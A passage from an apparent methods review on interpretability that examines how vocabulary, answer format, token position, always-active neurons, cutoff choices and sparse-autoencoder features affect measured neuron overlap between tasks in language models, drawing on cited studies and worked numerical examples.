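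Patching can help tell which. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 17 tasks, both as instructions and as worked examples. They looked for attention heads whose outputs translate into words describing the task, such as "cities" for naming capitals, and 73% of these heads were the same in both styles. They then copied the heads' average activations into prompts that did not say what the task was. Activations from either style raised accuracy, while activations from a related task had a weaker effect. This is good evidence of shared computation, although selecting heads by the words they produce probably favours heads that work in both styles.

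### Shared vocabulary

Language models have many neurons that respond to particular words. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that, in the lower half of the largest OPT models, a substantial proportion of neurons respond to only one to five tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that respond to a single token, to tokens starting with a given letter, or to the token just before the current one. Two tasks about cooking could share many such neurons even if one involves translation and the other addition.

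Minimal pairs cancel most of this overlap when the researcher uses attribution scores. Han and colleagues used minimal pairs and also controlled for prompt similarity. But minimal pairs don't cancel the effect of the words that differ between the two prompts. If two tasks both contrast "key" with "keys", neurons that detect those words can still appear in both active sets. Using separate word lists for each task fixes this but requires more examples.

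Another option is to give every task the same facts. After "Anna has 3 apples and Ben has 5", one prompt can ask for the total and another who has more. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to test whether a shared component changes its role when the task changes. Shared vocabulary still adds to the overlap, but it adds about the same amount to every pair of tasks, so it shouldn't change how the pairs rank. This approach severely limits which tasks can be compared, because few facts suit both a grammar task and a physics task.

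Differences in how text is written can also hide a relationship. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared the neurons most specific to sentences in their usual script with those most specific to the same sentences in Latin letters. In Llama-3.2-1B, the Jaccard index between the two sets was typically below 0.3. Dictionary features gave similarly low overlap. Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect on which neurons were selected. These results show that language-specific neurons depend heavily on script. But the researchers selected neurons with LAPE, which discards those that many languages share, so the measured overlap probably understates how much the two versions share overall.

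### Answer format

Unrelated tasks may share neurons because they require the same kind of answer, such as a letter, a number or "yes". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared science questions with a task that involved copying a colour from the prompt, both in multiple-choice format. With one attribution method, the two tasks' circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.46–0.86 when the units were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the shared heads attends to the answer labels in both tasks. The neuron circuits overlapped far less, so format may inflate overlap less when the units are neurons. Format still affects some neurons, such as the option-letter neurons that Chen and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B.

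The clearest test of format's effect changes only the format. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked models to judge the same texts on a scale from 1 to 5 and with labels such as yes and no. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed for grammar judgments in Gemma-3-12B, three were in the circuits for both formats, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the yes/no circuit. The format-specific heads were mostly in late layers.

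Small changes to a template can also affect overlap. When Feldhus and colleagues renamed the field labels in the prompt, the new circuits overlapped noticeably less with the old ones. When they paraphrased the instructions, the overlap was about the same as between circuits from two halves of the same data. Matched templates should therefore share labels such as "Question:" and "Sentence:" as well as the general layout.

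To remove the effect of format, a researcher can run each task in two formats and keep only the neurons that appear in both active sets. This doubles the work and drops some neurons that do belong to the task. A neuron that makes the cutoff in 70% of prompt samples has only a 49% chance of making it in two independent samples. Both tasks also need to use the same two formats, because different pairs of formats could leave different neurons in the final sets.

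### Token position

Some neurons respond to a token's position in the text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found them mainly in the first three layers, and Sun and colleagues found dictionary features that track the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. If the prompts for both tasks are about 40 tokens long and a researcher records activations at the last token, these units can appear in both active sets.

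When both prompts in a minimal pair have the same number of tokens, the position neurons cancel out. Feldhus and colleagues matched lengths this way. But suitable pairs can be scarce, and four of their five datasets yielded only 100–200 each.

For scores based on activation, the researcher can put varying amounts of unrelated text before the task. A neuron that responds to the fortieth token will then be active on only a few prompts. The added text may reduce the model's accuracy, so the researcher should check accuracy at each length. Moving the whole task is safer than reordering the items inside it, because reordering could change the method the model uses, as with the first and eighth entities.

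### Neurons active on nearly all text

Two tasks with different words, formats and lengths are still both text. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for grammar tasks with circuits for other tasks, such as tracking entities. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 between two grammar tasks and 0.11 between a grammar task and one of the others, and nearly all the overlaps were above chance. The paper leaves open whether the two groups overlap simply because all the tasks use language.

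Arora and colleagues found twelve always-active neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that appeared in the circuits for every dataset, and filtered them out by hand. Two circuits of 200 neurons each that shared only those twelve would have a Jaccard index of 0.03. Discounting neurons that many tasks use would also reduce their effect, but that requires a collection of tasks.

A neutral-text baseline works with only two. The researcher runs the model on ordinary text and rescores each neuron by how unusual its activation is on the task:

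score = (average on task − average on neutral text) / standard deviation on neutral text

Suppose one neuron averages 5.0 on neutral text, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 5.1 on the task, so its score is 0.2. A second neuron averages 0.2 on neutral text, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 1.4 on the task, so its score is 4. Ranking by activation would select the first neuron, which is always active, while ranking by score selects the second, which responds to the task.

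This correction removes polysemantic neurons only if they are also active on most text. A neuron that fires rarely, and for different reasons in tasks A and B, keeps a high score in both. Comparing the overlap before and after the correction therefore gives a rough idea of how much of it came from neurons that are active on most text.

But a neuron that is always active can still affect the answer. Sun and colleagues found a pair of dense features whose combined activation closely follows how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing the pair made the model's predictions more confident. Two tasks that depend on such a mechanism share some computation, and subtracting the baseline hides that sharing.

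The choice of neutral text also affects which neurons remain. Using encyclopaedia articles would remove neurons for ordinary English but leave those that respond to questions. Using unrelated multiple-choice questions as the neutral text would also remove many of the neurons that respond to the format, along with neurons used for any reasoning that multiple-choice questions generally require.

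## How does the cutoff change which tasks look related?

Even with better scores and better-matched prompts, a researcher has to choose a cutoff, and two tasks can look closely related at one cutoff and unrelated at another. A description like "the top 1% of neurons" doesn't fully define a cutoff, because several other choices affect which neurons are included.

### Fixed thresholds and top-k selection

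A fixed threshold gives broad tasks larger active sets than narrow ones, while top-k selection makes all sets the same size. Equal sizes simplify comparison but can misrepresent both kinds of task. Suppose one task depends on 50 neurons and another on 5,000, and a researcher keeps the top 1,000 for each. The narrow task's set then contains 950 neurons that hardly matter to it, and the broad task's set omits 4,000 that the task depends on.

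A fixed threshold works best with activation functions such as ReLU, which output exactly zero for inactive neurons. With gated activations, the researcher has to pick a threshold such as 0.1, and a value that suits one layer or model may not suit another.

Percentiles avoid this problem. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looks for language-specific neurons by measuring how much each neuron's activity overlaps between clusters of languages. Because these overlap values vary across models, it sets the threshold at a percentile across all neurons. But a percentile, like top-k selection, largely determines how many neurons pass, even in a model with very few language-specific neurons.

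Researchers also have to decide whether to rank all neurons together or select the same number from each layer. Suppose a model has an early layer that processes the text and a late layer that computes the answer, and two tasks use the same early neurons but share no late ones. If scores are higher in the late layer, the top 20 neurons for each task might include the same 2 early neurons and 18 different late ones, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.05. If the researcher takes 10 neurons from each layer instead, the tasks share 10 and the index is 0.33.

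Ranking all neurons together can favour some layers only because their scores are on a larger scale. Selecting neurons separately within each layer prevents this, but it gives a layer that contributes little as many places as one that contributes a lot. *SelectInfer* selects by layer, as does *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding neurons that behave consistently across a subject area. Han and colleagues rank all neurons together, so their overlaps aren't directly comparable with the other two, even at the same percentage.

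### Pooling over tokens and prompts

The researcher also needs a rule for combining a neuron's activations on different tokens. The most generous rule counts a neuron as active if it fires at least once. Suppose a neuron fires on a random 1% of tokens and each sample has 500 tokens. The probability that it never fires in a sample is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so it counts as active in about 99% of samples. If every neuron in the model behaved like this, two unrelated tasks would have a Jaccard index of about 0.99. In real text a neuron's firings tend to cluster, which weakens the effect.

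This rule also makes the active set depend on text length. The same neuron would count as active in only 39% of 50-token samples, so a task with long prompts gets a larger active set than one with short prompts.

In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored neurons by their contribution to each generated token, took the top 500 at each token, and merged these lists over the whole response. This limits the number of neurons per token but not per response. Qwen3-4B has 350,208 feed-forward neurons, so 500 is about 0.14% of them. If each token's 500 neurons were chosen at random, the merged set would contain 4.5% of all neurons after 32 tokens and 76% after 1,000. The actual merged set grows more slowly because many neurons appear in the lists for more than one token.

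The pooling rule affected one of the main findings, that correct answers to competition mathematics problems activated fewer neurons than incorrect ones. Keeping only the 2,000 highest-scoring neurons for each response made this difference less clear.

Ranking neurons by their average activation over tokens selects different neurons from ranking them by their maximum. Suppose neuron X has an activation of 10 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest, while neuron Y has an activation of 1 on every token. X ranks higher by maximum (10 against 1), but Y ranks higher by average (1 against 0.1). Ranking by average therefore selects more neurons that are always active, and these raise the overlap between unrelated tasks. Ranking by maximum selects more neurons that respond to rare details.

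Wang and colleagues go further by penalising inconsistency. They measure how much a neuron contributes to its block's output at each token, then use a cautious estimate of the average. This estimate is lower if the contribution varies a lot, so Neuron X would score badly.

Neurons can also be scored at a single position. Han and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. This avoids pooling over tokens but can miss earlier steps. In "The keys on the table", a neuron might detect the plural at "keys" and be inactive by "table". It would then be left out of the active set even if the model's answer depends on it.

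Finding a task's neurons also requires combining results across its prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* keeps the top K% of neurons for each prompt, then keeps only the neurons that appear in at least P% of a task's prompts. With K at 10 and P at 50, one of its attribution methods selects 173 neurons in Gemma 2 2B for hard science questions, 851 for addition and 6,874 for copying a colour from the prompt. Even if the science set were entirely inside the colour set, their Jaccard index would be only 0.025.

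The sets also grow at different rates as K rises, as the same model's sets for addition and Boolean logic illustrate.

| K | Neurons for addition | Neurons for Boolean logic | Highest possible Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 348 | 332 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 1,508 | 10,210 | 0.15 |

Raising K could therefore make these tasks look less related simply because their sets no longer have similar sizes.

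### A reversal between top-10 and top-100

Rankings can reverse even when all sets have the same size. The table shows three invented tasks, A, B and C.

| Neurons kept per task | Shared by A and B | Jaccard index | Shared by A and C | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 14 | 0.16 | 22 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.11 | 60 | 0.43 |

Task B looks much closer to task A than task C does when only the top 10 neurons are compared, but C looks closer when the top 100 are. The order changes somewhere between 20 and 50 neurons, and correcting for chance overlap wouldn't affect this change.

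This could happen if A were a multiple-choice biology task, B a multiple-choice task on another subject, and C a biology task in another format. A and B would share a few strong neurons that produce option letters, while A and C would share many weaker neurons related to biology. Both rankings would be accurate, but reporting only one cutoff would give a misleading account of what A has in common with the other tasks.

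### Forty-six tasks at four cutoffs

Han and colleagues tested whether their results depend on the cutoff. Their six models range from Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, to Mistral-Large, with 123 billion, and include two Qwen2.5 models, OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1. Of the 46 tasks, 8 involve language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 physical reasoning and 9 social reasoning. They included a task for a model only if the model answered both halves of at least 60% of the minimal pairs correctly, where guessing would give 25%. They scored neurons by attribution patching and averaged the Jaccard index for each pair of tasks over the models that could do both.

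The table gives the average Jaccard indices at each cutoff. The last three columns show the index expected by chance if every task's neurons come from the whole model, the same half of it, or the same quarter.

| Neurons kept | Same domain | Different domains | Ratio | Chance, whole model | Chance, same half | Chance, same quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.025% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
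| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.1% |

Tasks from the same domain overlap significantly more than tasks from different domains at every cutoff (p < 0.0001 each time), so the grouping doesn't depend on the choice of 0.1%. But it does get weaker, as the ratio of within-domain to between-domain overlap falls from 5.4 to 1.4. The ratio falls mainly because overlap between domains more than quadruples. Overlap within domains dips at 1% and ends only slightly higher than it started.

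How much of the rise is due to chance depends on whether the cutoffs are percentages of all neurons or only of those with positive scores. Han and colleagues describe the top 0.1% as a share of the neurons with positive scores, but their sets contain between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, which is 0.1% of all feed-forward neurons in the models with the fewest and the most (40 layers of 32,768 neurons and 88 layers of 28,672). The chance baseline should therefore come from the whole-model column. With that baseline, chance accounts for about 2.5 points of the 7.8-point rise in overlap between domains, and correcting for it only raises the ratio at the 5% cutoff from 1.4 to 1.5.

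But the whole-model baseline is probably too low. Only neurons with positive scores can enter a set, which may exclude about half the model's neurons. The neurons for all four domains are also mainly in the same middle and late layers. If these two restrictions limited every task to the same half of the model, the corrected ratio at 5% would be 1.8. If they limited every task to the same quarter, chance would produce an index of 11.1%, slightly more than the actual overlap between domains. At 0.1%, the overlap between domains is far above chance under any of these assumptions. A researcher using a loose cutoff should therefore calculate the chance level layer by layer.

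Wang and colleagues selected neurons by layer, so differences between layers can't distort their chance level in this way. They compared the neurons for mathematics, code and general text. The Jaccard index rose from 0.085 with the top 1% of neurons to 0.110 with the top 5% and 0.137 with the top 10%. After the standard correction for chance, the values are 0.080, 0.087 and 0.089, so most of the rise disappears.

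### What group averages leave out

The averages for the 46 tasks show that the domains stay distinct, but they don't show whether individual pairs keep their rank. If changing the cutoff lowered one pair's index from 0.20 to 0.05 and raised another's from 0.05 to 0.20, the domain average would stay the same. Addition and propositional logic could therefore look closely related at 0.1% and barely related at 1%, and the table would not show the change.

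The within-domain average also mostly reflects formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks form 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. At the 0.1% cutoff, the average index is 14.2% in formal reasoning, 12.7% in physical reasoning, 9.9% in language and 8.6% in social reasoning. The overall average is 12.9% when every pair has equal weight, but 11.4% when every domain does.

The design of the minimal pairs may explain some of the overlap within formal reasoning. In three of the four logic tasks, the two prompts differ only in whether the question asks for the right statement or the wrong one. A neuron that detects this word could score highly in all three tasks, even if the model solves them in different ways. In two of the physical tasks, the prompts differ in words such as "easier" and "harder", which might create some overlap with logic. A domain's average doesn't show how much of its overlap comes from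 such neurons.

### Disabling the neurons at each cutoff

Han and colleagues also varied the cutoff in their causal test on Qwen2.5-32B. They selected neurons for one task, then ran the model on another task, replacing those neurons' activations with their values on the other half of the minimal pair. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Neurons replaced | Tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains | Ratio |
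|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

The highest-scoring neurons are the most specific to their domain, which matches the overlap results. But lower-ranked neurons matter too, because the effect within a domain more than doubles as the cutoff loosens from 0.1% to 5%. A strict cutoff separates domains more cleanly partly because it leaves out neurons that the tasks depend on.

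It's unclear how much of the 16.6-point drop in other domains is due to shared computation, because replacing 5% of neurons might reduce accuracy whichever ones are chosen. A comparison with random sets of the same size would help settle this. The choice of replacement value matters less. Han and colleagues repeated the test at the 0.1% cutoff with zeros and with average activations. The drops were generally smaller than in the original test, but they were still larger within a domain than across domains.

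*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a similar trend with other tasks and models. It measured how much more accuracy a task loses when its own neurons are set to zero than when another task's neurons are. With one attribution method, the average difference fell from 29.4 percentage points at K = 10% to 18.1 at K = 30%. With a second method, it fell from 26.8 to 14.8.

### Could the domains just reflect the prompts?

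Han and colleagues used two checks to test whether the domains differ only in wording and subject matter. One was a comparison with GPT-2, which answered both halves of a minimal pair correctly 77% of the time in language, 9% in social reasoning, 5% in physical reasoning and 3% in formal reasoning. The last three figures are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer for both halves.

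In GPT-2, tasks from the same domain still overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks from different domains. Most of this difference came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio was 1.6 and only marginally significant (p = 0.05), while it stayed at 2.7 or higher when any other domain was left out.

This is weaker evidence against an explanation based on vocabulary than it looks. GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than the other models, so it probably represents subject matter less well. It also has only 36,864 feed-forward neurons, and 0.1% of them is 37 per task. Two sets of that size that share a single neuron have a Jaccard index of 1.4%, so the overlaps are bound to be noisy. And if the model barely distinguishes the two halves of a pair, attribution scores have little to measure.

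The other check compares neuron overlap with direct measures of prompt similarity. The researchers clustered the tasks by prompt similarity and used the adjusted Rand index to compare the clusters with the four domains. They then used a regression to estimate how much more two tasks overlap when they come from the same domain, holding prompt similarity fixed. The last column gives that estimate in standard deviations of neuron overlap.

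| Measure of prompt similarity | Agreement with the four domains | Remaining effect of sharing a domain |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's vectors for input tokens | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Neuron overlap, which scores 0.78, matches the domains much better than any of these measures. The effect of sharing a domain remains significant in every regression, but it is much smaller after controlling for sentence embeddings, the measure that best captures what a prompt is about. So some of the overlap within domains may reflect subject matter.

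Both checks use the top 0.1% of neurons. Looser cutoffs could include more neurons that respond weakly to a topic, so prompt similarity might explain more of the overlap.

### How the cutoff interacts with polysemantic neurons

A strict cutoff tends to count a neuron only for the task it contributes to most, while a loose one also counts it for tasks it contributes to less, as with the Titanic neuron.

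To see how the cutoff affects overlap, suppose every neuron has one main job and four minor ones, chosen at random, and each task uses 2% of all jobs. The strict cutoff counts only main jobs, while the loose one counts all five. The table gives the expected Jaccard index.

| Pair of tasks | Strict cutoff | Loose cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Half of their jobs in common | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| No jobs in common | 0 | 0.04 |

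Loosening the cutoff barely changes the score for the related pair but creates overlap in the unrelated pair. Similarly, across the 46 tasks, overlap stays fairly stable within domains but rises between them. Neurons' minor jobs may explain this, but a loose cutoff could also produce the same pattern by admitting neurons that serve the same general-purpose function in every task.

If the overlap comes from general-purpose neurons, the same neurons should appear in the sets for nearly all tasks, but if it comes from neurons' minor jobs, each pair of tasks should share its own neurons. *SelectInfer* offers some evidence at a very loose cutoff. It kept the 40% of neurons with the largest absolute activations in each layer of Llama 3.2 3B, for question answering, summarisation and translation. Any two tasks shared 68–72% of their active neurons, compared with 40% by chance, and about 60% were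 active for all three.

That leaves only 8–12% of each set for neurons that one pair shares but the third task doesn't use. If the three tasks shared the same core of neurons and the rest of each set were random, each pair would share roughly another 8%. Nearly all the overlap above chance therefore comes from neurons that all three tasks use, so very little of it could help rank one pair above another. The paper's other figure for different tasks, 24–26%, is so much lower that it probably comes from a different way of counting neurons.

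These results come from measuring activation. Attribution from minimal pairs cancels out many general-purpose neurons, so neurons' minor functions could account for more of the overlap in the study of 46 tasks. Counting how many tasks use each shared neuron at each cutoff would test this directly.

Strict cutoffs reduce both problems but make the scores noisier. Suppose each neuron in one task's set independently has a 30% chance of being in another's. The standard deviation of the shared percentage is then about 1.4 percentage points for sets of 1,000 neurons and about 14 for sets of 10. With sets of 10, a pair with a true overlap of 30% would often score higher than a pair with a true overlap of 40%.

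*Readable but Not Controllable* shows a ranking based on small sets reversing when the cutoff changes, although it compares two ways of scoring the same neurons rather than two tasks. Among the top 50 neurons, the two scoring methods' lists shared one neuron in the Meditron model and two in PMC-LLaMA, so a single neuron determined which model had more overlap. Among the top 100, the lists shared ten in Meditron and five in PMC-LLaMA, which reversed the order.

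Requiring neurons to recur across prompts can also make sets too small. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of only 3.9% of the neurons selected for each prompt. Hardly any neurons recurred in 85% of prompts, and disabling those few did much less damage than disabling the larger sets from looser cutoffs, so the stricter rule had removed neurons that mattered for the model's performance.

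A reasonable compromise is to choose the strictest cutoff at which different prompts for the same task produce similar sets of active neurons. These sets may still miss neurons that matter, and checking for that requires a separate causal test.

### Reporting overlap as a curve

A researcher can calculate the overlap at several values of the cutoff k and plot it as a curve. The values should increase by a roughly constant factor, such as 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000, because adding 100 neurons changes a set of 100 much more than a set of 10,000. The plot should also show the overlap expected by chance, which rises with k, and an uncertainty range for each point, calculated by resampling the prompts. If one pair of tasks has a higher curve than another at every k plotted, the claim that the first pair is more closely related doesn't depend on which of those cutoffs is used. If the curves cross,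 as they do for the invented tasks A, B and C, the researcher should report where.

With 46 tasks there are 1,035 pairs, too many curves to read. A rank correlation can summarise how well two cutoffs agree. Kendall's τ takes every two pairs of tasks, checks whether both cutoffs put them in the same order, and computes

τ = (comparisons that agree − comparisons that disagree) / all comparisons

Suppose B and C share one neuron in their top 10 and ten in their top 100, so their Jaccard index is 0.05 at both cutoffs. The pairs rank AB, AC, BC at the strict cutoff and AC, AB, BC at the loose one. The two rankings agree on two of the three comparisons and disagree on one, so τ is 0.33.

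Han and colleagues used this statistic to compare models rather than cutoffs. At the 0.1% cutoff, the average τ between two models was 0.70, so about 85% of comparisons agreed. If τ between two cutoffs in the same model were lower than 0.70, changing the cutoff would affect the ranking more than switching models.

A single τ for all pairs can be misleading when tasks fall into clear groups. Suppose all 290 within-domain pairs ranked above all 745 cross-domain pairs at both cutoffs, but the order inside each group was random. The expected τ would be 0.40, even though the cutoffs agreed only that within-domain pairs rank higher. The researcher should therefore also calculate τ separately for within-domain and cross-domain pairs. The within-domain value matters most to someone choosing between similar tasks, since domain averages don't distinguish tasks in the same domain.

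## Do dictionary features separate tasks better than neurons do?

Changing the cutoff can't separate two functions that a neuron performs equally strongly. A sparse autoencoder might separate them, because it replaces neurons with a larger dictionary of features, each ideally with one meaning. Two tasks that share a feature should then share part of the computation.

The simple model of accidental overlap shows how features could separate tasks better than neurons do. Two broad tasks with no features in common had a neuron overlap of 0.20, while two narrow tasks with 50 features each, 10 of them shared, had an overlap of only 0.16. Measuring overlap in features instead would give 0 for the broad pair and 10/90, or 0.11, for the narrow pair, correctly ranking the narrow pair as more related.

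Ma and colleagues similarly argue that unrelated training examples look alike because the same polysemantic neurons fire on both. They used dictionary features to choose 5% of a large instruction dataset for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The model then averaged 55.8 on five benchmarks, against 54.7 with the best rival selection method and 52.7 with a random 5%. They also report that dictionary features worked better than raw activations, but those activations came from a layer's output vector, not from the neurons inside its feed-forward block. Most comparisons that favour dictionary features have the same limitation.

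Real dictionaries also fall short of the ideal. Some features activate on a word regardless of its meaning in context, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that features from two training runs match poorly one to one.

### Overlap between classes of text

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how much SAEs reduce overlap in Gemma-2-2B. For each class in their labelled datasets, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, they found the 80 units with the highest average activation. Their overlap score is the number of units in every class's top 80 divided by the number in at least one class's top 80. In the base model, the units are coordinates of a layer's hidden state (its output vector).

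For parts of speech, the overlap fell from about 38% in the base model to about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 features. An SAE with 65,000 features had less overlap on every dataset. Four random sets of 80 units would almost never have a unit in common, even in the base model, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

They then repeated the measurement with a different cutoff, top-p, which apparently keeps the strongest units until they account for a share p of the total activation. These are the overlaps at p = 0.6.

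| Dataset | Classes | Base model | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 42.3% | 19.4% | 13.0% |
| Emotions | 6 | 37.2% | 14.8% | 7.2% |
| News topics | 4 | 31.3% | 14.1% | 8.1% |
| Named entities | 7 | 24.2% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Encyclopaedia categories | 14 | 11.6% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

The SAEs greatly reduce overlap but barely change the order of the datasets. The smaller SAE gives the same order as the base model, and the larger one swaps only two pairs of neighbours. This is weak evidence about ranking, because a unit is less likely to be in every set when there are more classes, and that alone could keep the order similar.

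Some of the reduction in overlap may have little to do with polysemanticity. Ranking by average activation favours units that are active on all text, and every hidden-state coordinate has some value on every token. An SAE can put much of this constant activity into the fixed vector b its decoder adds, so that activity no longer appears in any feature. Subtracting a neutral-text baseline from the hidden state might produce part of the same reduction. The remaining overlap isn't necessarily due to polysemanticity either, since a feature for position in the sentence could be active on both nouns and verbs.

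Fereidouni and colleagues also measured how differently each unit behaves across classes, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance is 0 if a unit's activations have the same distribution in every class and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. In Gemma, the average ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 for hidden-state coordinates, depending on the dataset, and from 0.45 to 0.71 for the larger SAE. In the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding ranges were 0.29–0.44 and 0.60–0.72. But any unit that is active for only one class scores the maximum of 1, so a feature that fires on just a few tokens can reach that maximum by chance.

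The attempts to erase a class are more informative about overlap scores. One method switched off all of a class's top units and compared the damage to that class with the damage to the others. Like an overlap score, this method treats each unit as all or nothing, and with it SAE features were more selective than hidden-state coordinates in only 19 of 40 comparisons. Two gentler methods weakened each unit according to how well its activation distinguished the class. SAE features were more selective in 38 of 40 comparisons with the first and in all 40 with the second.

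The all-or-nothing method may have done badly because its sets included 20–30% of all units in Gemma. Only about 100 features are active on a typical token, so switching off that much of the dictionary could remove nearly all of them. Still, the contrast suggests that much of an SAE's advantage comes from graded activations, which an active set discards.

### Features shared by in-context tasks

Classes of text aren't tasks. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compared four tasks that Gemma-2-2B has to work out from examples in the prompt:

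- **Copying:** find an earlier occurrence of a random sequence of words and give the word that followed it.
- **Word content:** learn which trigger words go with which label.
- **PrOntoQA:** complete invented rules, such as "Every storpist is a".
- **Translation:** translate a word after seeing other words translated.

They used three SAEs for the same layer, each with about 65,000 features. The ReLU SAE is the kind that Bricken and colleagues trained. The TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. The Matryoshka SAE is a TopK variant that also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one.

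A feature counted as used by a task if it was active just before the answer on at least 90% of the prompts and passed a similar test within groups of prompts that shared the same examples. These tests left between 4 and 78 features per task. For each SAE, the table gives the pair of tasks with the highest Jaccard index and the number of features they share, calculated from the index and the set sizes.

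| SAE | Most similar pair | Set sizes | Shared features | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Copying and word content | 5 and 9 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Matryoshka | Word content and translation | 14 and 16 | 8 | 0.36 |
| ReLU | Word content and PrOntoQA | 25 and 78 | 12 | 0.13 |

All three overlaps are much larger than random sets would produce. But the rule selects features that fire on nearly every prompt, so some of the shared features may be active on most text.

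The most similar pair is different in each SAE, even though the model, layer and prompts are the same. Small sets make this more likely. If copying and word content shared three features in the TopK SAE instead of four, their index would be 0.27. In the ReLU SAE, the index for the same pair couldn't be above 0.20, because copying has only 5 features and word content has 25. In the Matryoshka SAE, word content shares eight features with both PrOntoQA and translation. Its index with PrOntoQA is lower (0.31) only because PrOntoQA has 20 features and translation has 16.

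Hoang and colleagues checked whether the features matter by switching off each task's set on prompts the model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 18% without the nine word-content features from the TopK SAE, compared with 94% when they switched off nine other features with similar activity. Without the five copying features from the ReLU SAE, accuracy was still 96%. Copying evidently depends on much more than those five features, so their overlap with other sets is weak evidence of which tasks copying resembles.

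None of the features for the four tasks appeared in a fifth set, for recalling which country a city is in. This is unsurprising in the TopK SAE, where the recall set has 2,828 features, about 4% of the dictionary, and even the largest of the four task sets (22 features) would share only about one with it by chance. It is surprising in the ReLU SAE, where the recall set has 12,900 features and would share about 15 of PrOntoQA's 78 by chance.

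The separation may partly come from how the researchers chose the features. For recall, they looked for features that change the model's answer when copied from a prompt about one city to a prompt about another. Such features have to differ between cities. For the other tasks, they looked for features that are active on almost every prompt. These two rules would tend to select different features even if the tasks shared some computation.

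### Shared features with opposite signs

In *PULSE*, Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for features that indicate which worked examples will help a model when included in its prompt. For each of 64 queries, they tried 32 sets of examples and recorded how much each set helped and how active each feature was. They gave a feature a positive weight if it tended to be more active with the more helpful sets and a negative weight if it tended to be less active. In Gemma-2-2B, they kept the 512 most positive and 512 most negative features out of 16,384.

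The comparison covered four datasets on news topics, emotions in dialogue, opinions in restaurant reviews, and opinions in laptop reviews. The two review datasets had 1,024 features each and shared 207 of them, a Jaccard index of 0.112. The other pairs shared between 87 and 140 features, with indices between 0.044 and 0.073.

Two random sets of 1,024 features would share 64, for an index of 0.032. That baseline assumes that any feature in the dictionary could have been selected, but a feature that never fires on these datasets can't get a weight. If only 11,000 features ever fired, random sets drawn from them would share about 95, at least as many as four of the six pairs share. Only the review pair is clearly related by this measure. The overlap between restaurant reviews and emotions is the next largest, but it is noticeably smaller.

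Many of the shared features also have opposite signs in different datasets.

| Datasets that share the feature | Number of features | Mixed signs | Mixed signs if signs were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 497 | 44% | 50% |
| Three | 64 | 61% | 75% |
| Four | 4 | 75% | 87.5% |

The percentage of features with mixed signs rises with the number of datasets because a feature's sign has more chances to differ. The last row covers only four features, three of which have mixed signs. In the first two rows, signs agree slightly more often than they would by chance.

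Feature 5435, for example, has a positive weight in restaurant reviews, where the text that activates it most describes an owner who "always has a smile". In the emotion dataset it has a negative weight, and its top example is "feeling good, feeling great !!!". The feature seems to respond to cheerful language in both datasets. A Jaccard index counts it as shared, even though stronger activation goes with helpful examples in one dataset and unhelpful ones in the other.

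A shared feature with opposite signs is weak evidence of relatedness because unrelated uses of a feature would produce opposite signs about half the time. Suppose a fraction g of the features shared by exactly two datasets serve the same function in both and always agree in sign, while the rest agree half the time. The share with mixed signs is then (1 − g)/2. If that share is 0.44, g is about 0.12, so about one in eight of these shared features would serve the same function in both datasets.

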